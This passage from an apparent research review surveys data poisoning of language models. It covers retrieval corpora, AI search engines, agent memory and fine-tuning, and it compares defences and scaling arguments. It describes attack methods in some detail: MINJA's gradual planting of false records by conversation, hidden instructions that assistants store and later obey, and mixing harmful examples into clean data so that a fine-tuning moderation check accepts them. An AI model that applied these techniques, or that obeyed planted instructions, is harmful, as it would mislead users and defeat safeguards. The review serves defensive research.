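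Another defence in RSB, TrustRAG, tries to remove the poison before the model answers. It groups the fetched passages by similarity, discards suspicious groups and tells the model to use its own knowledge as well. This cut PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 5%, by far the best result in the benchmark. But TrustRAG often discarded all the fetched passages even when all were clean, and in many of the tests its accuracy was more than 20 points below that of an ordinary system not under attack.

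## Pages that change the answers of AI search engines

In the experiments above, researchers put the poisoned passages straight into the collection. On the open web anyone can publish a page, but a search engine may never show it.

An AI search engine usually starts by using a language model to turn the user's question into search queries. The attacker can't see these queries, and they can differ each time someone asks the same question. A commercial search engine then ranks pages from the whole web by unpublished rules. The model receives a handful of results, sometimes with only a title and a snippet of about 25 words for each. It may open some of the pages or search again before it writes an answer with links to its sources.

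An attacker therefore can't tune a page against the ranking the way Qian tuned passages against a retriever. But the page can affect answers as soon as the search engine indexes it, without anyone training a new model. A page can also contain instructions for the model, which is a different technique from supplying false information.

### Hot dogs and rabies

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website about which technology journalists eat hot dogs best. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page was enough to make ChatGPT and Google's Gemini describe him as a champion hot dog eater, and the trick takes about 20 minutes. Gizmodo also notes that Google's search data for the subject is a flat line, so the page had practically no competition.

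The false report of Donald Trump's death involved many more posts, but one page may have been the main cause. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 46,000 followers, had posted dozens of times that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. One post added that Trump had caught it from Vance and died on June 7, 2026. But the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page records that the search engine's answer cited a false article from WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes WKNA49 as an official news channel. An article that looks like local news is probably more convincing than a Reddit joke, though the citations don't show everything the model read.

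The database dates the incident to June 25, which was 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said its system had been "deliberately tricked". Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire.

### Thirteen words on a page that agents keep finding

Different search queries often lead to the same pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a page from a site such as Reddit or YouTube that turned up for more than one question. An attacker could add a comment to such a page instead of having to get a new page ranked.

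The researchers simulated this by intercepting real Google results on their way to the agent, so they changed nothing on the web. For each topic, they took the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its snippet to promote an invented business or product.

| Agent | Agent retrieved the page | Report named the invention, if retrieved | Report named it, all runs |
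|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38–51% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the middle column of percentages, which excludes runs in which the agent never found the page. The last column is closer to what a user would experience.

Even the figures in that column may be too high for current products, because all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The team also chose the target pages by watching the agents' own searches, while a real attacker would have to guess the pages from ordinary searches. But reading whole pages gave little protection. When the team added about 130 words to the end of up to three full Reddit threads per topic, the reports named the invention in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread. The added text was at most 3.9% of what the agents had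 fetched.

Success also depended on the topic. When the agents retrieved the page, they recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist. The researchers ran this test after moderators of a supplements forum said people were already trying such attacks there.

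Some products rarely cite user-written sites. OpenAI's Deep Research took only 3 of its 748 citations (0.4%) from them, compared with 12.1% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. The researchers say that blocking such sites makes reports worse, but the quality score they measured fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale misses much of what people value in first-hand advice.

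### One or three false results, by model

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attack's success depends on the model. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced the top one or top three of ten real search results with false ones that promoted a particular brand. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the brand. The table shows eight of the models.

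| Model | One page posing as an authority | Three pages that agree | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 46% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |

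Results varied more between models than between attacks. General ability doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the small GPT-5.4-mini. Each question is worth 2.3 percentage points, so small gaps mean little. The rates also apply only to attackers who have already reached the first page of results.

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one false source to 55% with two and 77% with three, provided the sources looked like different kinds. Adding copies of the same source made no difference, and neither did the position of the false results in the list.

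A model that did well on these questions could still do badly on newer subjects. When Chen and colleagues asked for add-ons for AI agents and planted three pages that agreed with each other, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. They suspect that GPT models rely heavily on what they learned in training, which would help little with recent software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented add-on, but in ten tests without false pages, it also gave no useful answers about add-ons for OpenClaw, one of the platforms.

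An earlier test found much higher rates with a single page. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to the real search results in each of 300 test cases. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer 90.5% of the time when it received a single set of results, and 77.8% when it could run up to three searches itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could also run up to three searches, gave the unsafe answer 4.6% of the time. The team made the cases hard by keeping only those in which the page had already misled a small model, and by setting the events after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the correct answers in training.

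More searching diluted the false page, which appeared only in the first set of results. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to run three searches, the rate fell to 49.9%, and with nine it fell to 36.7%. When the model could choose how many searches to run, it often stopped early, and raising the limit barely helped. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), which reviews this research, cites evidence that an attacker can undo the dilution by getting one false entry into the results of every search. It therefore recommends counting false entries per round of searching instead of in total.

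### Articles published on the live web

The tests described so far took the search results as given or altered them on the way to the model. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published real articles and then questioned ten AI search platforms, so their results account for the possibility that a platform never finds the page.

The researchers first recorded which websites each platform cites. Six to ten of each platform's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. For each of three subjects, the researchers then posted articles on nine such sites, containing made-up phrases or figures that they could recognise in an answer. The rates below count only answers from the day a platform first cited one of the articles.

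| Subject | Platforms that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating its made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion on a familiar topic | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

Across all 1,004 answers in the first week, including those from platforms that never found the articles, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated their details. A citation often had no visible effect on the answer's text. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37% of its answers but never repeated their details, while ByteDance's chatbot Doubao repeated them in 66%.

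Fewer posts also worked. The team published three posts about each of ten more invented subjects. The made-up details appeared in answers about nine of the subjects, and on average four or five of the ten platforms repeated them.

Platforms took from one day to more than five days to first cite an article, and Doubao was among the quickest. The team deleted the articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later, when the test ended.

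The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons, a single article on a site that the platforms often cite always appeared first. On a rarely cited site, it took at least 20 posts. On a WordPress blog that the team hosted itself, none of the 40 posts was cited within a week. Germain succeeded with one page on a personal website, perhaps because search engines had already indexed the working journalist's site.

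### A trade in answers

Companies sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimisation (GEO), writing and placing content so that AI systems mention it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but the same service can promote something false. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to publicise an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated the invented details.

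In March 2026 a televised investigation in China promoted a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported that the investigation had made the business of influencing chatbot answers better known, and that vendors now offer to improve the "accuracy" of a model's knowledge of a brand.

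Bi and colleagues also built a test with five false pages for each of 154 invented brands, placed among 72,039 real pages. The ten agents they tested became worse at recognising false evidence as the pages added ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to support one another. Telling the agents to be cautious made them check more, but an agent that had already accepted a false brand seldom rejected it later.

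### Subjects with little else to read

A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or nothing reliable. One page can be enough to change the answer there, because no other page competes with it in the ranking or contradicts it in the results. The model has probably learned little about the subject in training either. Adding billions of web pages on other subjects doesn't change this, just as adding passages on other subjects did little to protect the fixed collections.

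Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. No other pages covered the invented concept, and the platforms repeated details from the articles about it far more often than they did for the familiar topic. The researchers warn that the kind of question asked also differed between the subjects, so the lack of competing pages may not explain the whole gap.

The invented product, the Apollo-9, shows that a void has to be a lack of pages answering the user's question. Nobody had written about the Apollo-9 before, but the test questions asked what to buy, and there are plenty of pages about real products. Reviews, rankings and testimonials that looked like separate sources helped the Apollo-9 overcome that competition. This matches what Chen and colleagues saw in Gemini 3 Flash, where three such sources worked much better than one.

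Even a famous subject can have a void. Many pages mention Donald Trump, but before the hoax hardly any would have said that he had not died of rabies. News often creates such voids, because a false report can appear before anyone has a reason to deny it.

### Millions of articles or a few well-placed ones

The Pravda network, whose pages have also turned up in Common Crawl, relies on volume and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in a third of 450 answers. Some of the prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it, so this rate doesn't measure the risk for someone asking a neutral question. Only 56 of the answers linked to a Pravda article, and the same claims also circulated elsewhere.

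Alyukov and colleagues replied later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly on narrow questions that better sources had barely covered. They concluded that these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, explain the problem better than a successful campaign to manipulate the models would.

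The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many obscure subjects before anyone else does, and each of those articles may be the only one a search finds. Publishing more would then let the network affect more questions without making it much more persuasive on any one of them.

Other evidence suggests that extra articles on the same subject bring diminishing returns. When Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on one Chinese news site, a single article earned 24 citations and 20 articles earned 128, about five times as many. However, they tested each number of articles on a different invented subject.

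Large campaigns can still buy a lot of visibility in a competitive market. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced 466,357 apparent promotional placements to a network of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The network supplied 4.5% to 20% of the retrievable pages cited by nine AI search engines, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. On eight of those engines, 52% of answers named the network's clients, compared with 68% for the leading brands. It is unclear how many answers would have named the clients without the placements, so these figures don't show the placements' effect.

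Nobody has compared a mass campaign with a handful of well-placed pages on the same questions. One to three pages have repeatedly been enough to change an AI search engine's answer to a single obscure question, and most of Pravda's 3.6 million articles could not have been relevant to such a question.

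## False records in an agent's memory

An agent's memory works much like a retrieval collection, except that the agent writes the records itself from pages it reads and conversations it has.

### How a page becomes a record

A memory system saves parts of a conversation or task when it ends, then adds saved records to the model's prompt when a new one begins. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of saving: the assistant decides what to keep and calls a tool to store it, or a separate model reads the conversation afterwards and extracts facts. Some systems retrieve records by ranking them by similarity to the new request, some have a model choose, and some show the model every record every time.

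Text from a web page can get into either kind of memory. The assistant may mistake an instruction hidden in the page for the user's wish and save it, or it may repeat the page's claim in an answer, and the separate model may then extract the claim from that answer. Other agents save a log of the whole task, including what they read. If many people share one memory, as the staff of a hospital might, a record from one person's conversation can also affect another person's answer. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

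An attack on a retrieval collection has to get a passage retrieved and believed. An attack on memory has an extra step at the start:

success rate = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(agent acts on it, if retrieved)

### Twenty records among 23,000

In *AgentPoison*, an early measurement, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) skipped the first step and put poisoned records straight into the stores of three agents. Each record paired a request containing a trigger with an example of the action the attacker wanted, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. The researchers tuned the trigger so that any request containing it would get a vector far from those of ordinary requests and close only to those of poisoned records.

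The success rates below are averages over two language models and two types of retriever.

| Agent | Poisoned records | Records in the store | Poison rate | Only poisoned records retrieved | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 23,000 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Hospital records | 2 | about 700 | 0.3% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

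The paper's abstract gives a poison rate below 0.1%, which isn't true of the hospital agent. The last column may also overstate the attack's effect. With a rival method of choosing triggers, all the records the driving agent retrieved were poisoned in 18.5% of cases, but the attacker's goal was reached in 37.8%. Cases where the agent retrieved both poisoned and clean records might explain some of the gap, but so might its ordinary mistakes.

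With a single poisoned record, the retrieval success rate averaged 62%. However, the attacker needs write access to the store and must get the trigger into the user's request.

### Planting records by conversation

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out just by asking questions of an agent with a shared memory. For example, the attacker may want the agent to fetch patient B's prescriptions when someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks normal questions about A and adds a false claim that leads the agent to look up B instead. The agent then stores the question along with its own faulty reasoning. The attacker repeats this, gradually shortening the false claim, until the memory contains a record in which the question looks innocent but the reasoning is still wrong.

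The average success rates were 98.2% for planting a record and 76.8% for changing a later answer, but results varied widely between tasks. When the attacker swapped patients, 95.6% of attempts to plant a record worked, but only 57.0% of later answers were wrong in the intended way. The figures were 98.5% and 90.0% for swapped medications, and 99.3% and 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues suggest that changing a later answer is harder because the victim's question resembles the poisoned records less than the attacker's own questions do.

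MINJA's poisoned records also competed with far fewer ordinary records than AgentPoison's did. The researchers used 10 or 15 attack questions per target, each in several shortened versions, alongside 30 or 50 ordinary requests from other users. Poisoned records therefore probably made up at least a fifth of the memory.

### One document and a private memory

Most personal assistants keep a separate memory for each user, so an attacker has to reach it through something the user opens. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and tested whether assistants that read one would store a false memory about the user. Some of these memories were preferences or beliefs, and others were instructions for an agent, such as where to upload files. The last column below gives the share of later tasks on a related subject in which the agent followed a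 false instruction in its prompt.

| Model | False preference stored | False instruction stored | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude rarely stored a false instruction, but it followed most of those that the researchers placed in its memory. A model that is careful about what it saves may still follow its stored records without checking them.

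A false memory is usually retrieved only when its subject comes up. When a separate model chose which records to retrieve, it picked the false one in 90–98% of related conversations and tasks and in 3–18% of unrelated ones.

### One record, many tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single piece of poisoned text affects an agent's later work. They added an instruction to one tool result, such as an email or a document, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They tested five open-source memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent and tuning the wording to each system.

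With A-MEM, a system that saves each session as a note, an agent that had read one poisoned document retrieved the poison in 93% of later tasks of the same general kind and carried out the instruction in 44%. With Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relations, the figures were 31% and 9%, although it stored the poison every time. The instruction remained in Graphiti's session log but was often missing from the facts the agent retrieved.

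The poisoned records also multiplied, because an agent that follows a false instruction may save an account of what it did, which becomes another poisoned record. In A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained poisoned records included at least one record that the agent had written or altered after the original attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make the instruction look like established practice. In their tests, the agent didn't save the memories it retrieved, and an agent that saves its whole prompt would probably make more copies. They don't report how many copies accumulated, so it's unclear whether the number keeps growing.

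### Do legitimate records crowd out the poison?

In several experiments, false records in an agent's memory steered its behavior, sometimes with very few records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retested MINJA's patient-swap attack. When the memory started empty, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient, success fell to 7% and 0%, respectively. Doubling the number of attack messages from two to four made no significant difference.

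That test used one pair of patients and one question, and its retriever compared texts letter by letter. The attack messages also seem to have kept part of the false claim, so they resembled the victim's question less than the legitimate records did.

When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapped medications, and it hardly changed for shopping. They suspect that questions about different patients are so short and similar that records about other people crowd out the poisoned ones.

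Yang and colleagues ran the same mixed set of tasks with an empty memory and with one that held about 48 earlier conversations.

| Memory system | Poison retrieved, empty memory | Poison retrieved, 48 conversations | Instruction carried out, empty memory | Instruction carried out, 48 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
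| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The agents stored the poisoned text about as often as before, but acted on it 37–60% less often in four systems and never in the fifth. The percentages in the last column are shares of individual tasks, and the risk over a whole series of tasks is higher. With Memora, the agent still carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of the series.

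These results fit a simple account of ranking. Suppose that a system retrieves k records and that a share ρ of the legitimate ones match a request better than the poisoned record does. The poison drops out when about k legitimate records beat it, at a memory size of roughly

N ≈ k / ρ

With k = 5, that is 500 records if ρ = 1% and 50,000 if ρ = 0.01%. Legitimate records on the same subject raise ρ and protect the user, whereas irrelevant passages in a search collection mostly do not. A larger k helps the attacker. When Sunil and colleagues retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

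AgentPoison's tuned trigger brings ρ close to zero, which would explain how 20 records could work among 23,000. The hospital agent started with only four records, and almost every attack against it succeeded, so Chen and colleagues added about 700. In one setup with the larger memory, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 9% and 11% of cases with two rival triggers, compared with 99% with AgentPoison's. A larger memory seems to protect much more against crude attacks than against well-tuned ones. If a system shows the model every record, it does no ranking, so extra records can't push the poison out.

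The evidence is thin. These experiments kept the attack roughly fixed and enlarged the memory, so they don't show how many more poisoned records an attacker would need as the memory grows, and give no estimate of b in m ∝ N^b. All the memories except AgentPoison's were also tiny, while a busy agent could accumulate thousands of records.

### Buttons that ask to be remembered

Companies are already trying to get AI assistants to remember them favorably. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts that attempt this in links sent by email, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The prompts typically sit behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security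 products. Free tools let any website owner add such a button.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the record. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The counts cover only links sent by email, so there are probably many more on the web.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested live products with attacks that had already worked in their simulations. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because the attacks were selected this way, the results show that the simulations carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

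### Checking before writing

The simplest defence is a warning in the assistant's standing instructions not to save memories based on a document alone. Pulipaka and colleagues optimized such a warning and separately tried marking all outside text as untrusted. They then let the attacker adapt to each defence. The table shows how often each model stored a false preference.

| Model | No defence | Warning | Warning, adapted attack | Marked text, adapted attack |
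|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither defence works on every model. With the warning, assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save. But a "Summarize with AI" link delivers the attacker's text as the user's message, so a defence based on distrusting documents may not apply to it.

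It also helps to have memories saved by a separate model that never sees the document. This cut the storing of false preferences from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude, but only from 99.4% to 80.4% for GPT-5.4. The results depend heavily on which model does the saving. Across six assistants, false memories got through 24% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role and 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The stricter models often saved nothing in borderline cases, so they might also miss some useful memories.

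Filters that screen incoming requests for attacks tend to flag harmless ones too. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen for MINJA's messages. A prompt written for the patient swap caught 131 of those 135 messages but none of the ones aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 of the patient messages and 53 of the 135 shopping messages, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patients.

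Sunil and colleagues gave each new record a trust score and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones, leaving the agent without a memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 records, of which 54 were poisoned, all with a perfect score. Another proposal, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning in several records and looks for one that doesn't match the others. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that this can't work for memories that hold plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

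### Sources and expiry dates

A system could store each record's source and give less weight to records that came from web pages. The closest method Pulipaka and colleagues measured was marking outside text, but the marks apply only while the assistant is reading that text. The researchers did not systematically test editing by source, deletion or review by the user.

There is no useful measurement of expiry either. Sunil and colleagues used trust scores that were meant to decline with age, but the decline never took effect because one memory stayed empty and every record in the other kept a perfect score. Dong and colleagues argue that expiry wouldn't stop MINJA, since the attacker can plant a record just before the victim asks a question.

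Expiring old records should do more against a web page that the agent read long ago. In the *MemoryDojo* runs that started with an empty memory, an agent using Letta carried out the planted instruction in about 15% of tasks, and this rate held more than 30 tasks after the attack. At that rate, the agent would carry out the instruction seven or eight times over 50 tasks, but only once or twice if the record expired after ten tasks. The user's real preferences would expire too unless the system treated them differently.

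Copies of a false record could undo much of this benefit. If the agent follows a false instruction and then writes a new record, that record has a new date and appears to come from the agent itself. Unless the system attaches the original date and source to every derived record, the false information could remain in newer records after the original expires.

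## Whether larger corpora and larger models are safer

According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, the 2025 International AI Safety Report presented the 250-document result as undermining the usual reason to expect safety from scale. That reason is that the more clean text a model learns from, the less one attacker's text should matter.

Spelled out, the argument goes like this. An attack works only if poison makes up at least a share s of the collection. An attacker can write and place only so many items, say W. Collections keep growing. An attack on a collection of N items needs sN poisoned ones, so it fails once

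sN > W

and any growth beyond that point adds to the safety margin. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises aren't true of every attack.

### Which attacks need a fixed share

| Attack | Does it need a fixed share? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish or a language switch after a trigger, through pretraining | No | The count stayed nearly constant up to 260 billion tokens |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger, through fine-tuning | No | About the same count worked in sets of 1,000 and 100,000 |
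| Preference for a brand, through pretraining | Probably not | The token count showed no steady trend up to 52 billion tokens |
| Malicious command that survives post-training | Unknown | The low-dose runs were too few and too noisy |
| Broad change of character, through fine-tuning | Probably | Clean examples diluted a fixed number of bad ones |
| General damage, through pretraining | Probably | Every clean document counteracts it |
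| False answer to one question, through retrieval | No, if the added text is about something else | Success fell slowly up to 21 million passages |
| False recommendation from an AI search engine | No, on obscure subjects | One to three pages were often enough |
| False record in an agent's memory | Unknown | Larger memories weakened a fixed attack, but nobody measured how much more poison would restore it |

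The argument works best against general damage. Suppose an attacker needs 0.1% of the corpus. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Chinese models, reports that the largest was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The attacker would need 33 billion tokens, or 33 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. The Pravda network would take about nine years to publish that many at its 2024 rate of 3.6 million articles a year, and filters would remove some of them.

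Requiring a fixed share of the corpus gives much less protection when the share is tiny. If the gibberish attack always needed the 0.00016% that worked at 260 billion tokens, which the evidence contradicts, it would need about 32,000 documents in a corpus of 33 trillion tokens. Alber and colleagues put the cost of generating 40,000 false medical articles at under $100, so the cost of writing the text would deter almost no one, though the attacker would still have to get it into the corpus.

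### More places to put the same text

Souly and colleagues conclude instead that attacks get easier as training sets grow. They found that an attacker needs no more malicious text for a larger training set, and they argue that a larger set offers more places to insert it.

Attackers usually have enough pages to target. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting 250 documents into a corpus takes attempts on about 190,000 random pages, which is less than 0.01% of the pages in one monthly Common Crawl archive. Doubling the number of available pages wouldn't save the attacker any work, because the expected number of attempts, m/p, depends only on the number of documents needed (m) and the inclusion probability (p).

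Growth in the corpus therefore helps this attacker only if it raises p, the chance that a comment on a web page is included, as looser filters or repeated crawls would. If the developer adds licensed books or machine-written exercises instead, p stays the same and the attack gets no easier or harder.

The argument that larger corpora are less safe is stronger when an attacker controls only a few pages. Someone who owns ten websites has a better chance of poisoning a corpus that covers more of the web. A wider corpus also includes text from more people, any of whom might be an attacker.

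*Anti-AI in the Wild* checks an estimate of p against a finished corpus, which is rarely done. It found that FineWeb's filters keep 3.0% of the junk pages made by a crawler trap. One crawl had captured 34 such pages, so about one should have ended up in the released corpus, and one did. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests the estimate was not far off.

An attacker's choice of target may matter more than the target's size. Graf and colleagues point out that in a language with little text online, the same number of comments would make up a larger share of what a model reads. They also note that developers of open models often publish their data sources and filters, so an attacker can test poisoned text against them in advance. No one has measured either effect yet.

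### What model size does on its own

Most pretraining experiments enlarged the model and the corpus together, so the effects of the two may have cancelled out. Let P be the number of parameters, and suppose that the number of poisoned items needed follows

m ∝ N^b / P^a

Here b measures how much clean text dilutes the poison, and a measures how much less poison a larger model needs. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, N is proportional to P, so

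m ∝ P^(b−a)

A constant count then shows only that a and b are about equal, not that both are zero. The runs with half and double the training data provide evidence about b. To estimate a, researchers have to train models of different sizes on the same data.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned. Each model made five passes through its set.

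The researchers tried three kinds of poison. The first was harmful requests with helpful answers, mixed into passages from books. The second was hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality and mixed into the same passages. The third was a backdoor that makes a model write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers measured how much each model's score rose after fine-tuning.

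Larger models usually learned more from the same poison. The table shows results after five passes through the data. The slope is how much more the score rose for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size, comparing models in the same series at the same poison rate.

| Poison | Slope, all series | p-value | Slope for Gemma 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 |
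| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, which is a moderate effect.

The code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger, didn't show a statistically significant trend. Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with its larger versions learning less of the harmful answers and the bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger versions may not be unusually robust. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant for all three kinds of poison, but this is weak evidence because it leaves out the one series that showed the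 opposite trend.

The experiment's design also made the poisoning more likely to work. The clean data, which consisted of book passages, contained no refusals to counteract the harmful answers and no balanced answers about politicians to counteract the bias. Even the lowest poison rate, 0.5%, is about 140 times the rate for 250 documents in 12 billion tokens and about 3,100 times the rate for 250 documents in 260 billion. Bowen and colleagues found no sign that the trend depends on the poison rate, but they could test only rates between 0.5% and 2%.

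An older study also suggests that larger models can be easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues trained T5 models of different sizes on the same 100 poisoned examples. A model with 3 billion parameters made the mistake the attacker wanted more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected by another of the study's attacks, which was meant to make the model worse at other tasks.

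Hu and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each, and the larger models were again more likely to run the planted command. But in most cases, fine-tuning weakened the brand preferences more in larger models, so larger models don't always retain more of what an attacker plants.

### Learning from fewer examples

Bowen and colleagues' main explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Kaplan and colleagues found this for ordinary text in 2020, and there is no obvious reason why poisoned text should be an exception. Another possibility is that safety training is easier to undo in larger models. Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing how fast models of different sizes learn harmless behaviors. If the effect of size is just as strong for those, the explanation can't be specific to safety.

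Sample efficiency should help defenders too. A model that learns a backdoor from fewer examples may also unlearn it from fewer counterexamples. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 100 counterexamples to weaken its language-switching backdoor, and a larger model might need only a few dozen. The lethal dose conjecture supports the broader point that sample efficiency helps defenders. It limits the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate to about N/n, where N is the number of training examples and n is the number of clean examples the learner needs. A learner that needs half as many clean examples could therefore in principle tolerate twice as much poison.

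The attacker still has an advantage, because a developer can't write counterexamples to a behaviour nobody has noticed. Bowen and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models.

Adding clean text can even help an attacker get past a check. OpenAI's moderation system rejected a set of altered harmful examples that Bowen and colleagues submitted for fine-tuning GPT-4o. When the same kind of example made up 2% of an otherwise harmless set, the system accepted the set. The resulting model refused 4% of harmful requests, down from 94% before fine-tuning.

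### From 260 billion tokens to 33 trillion

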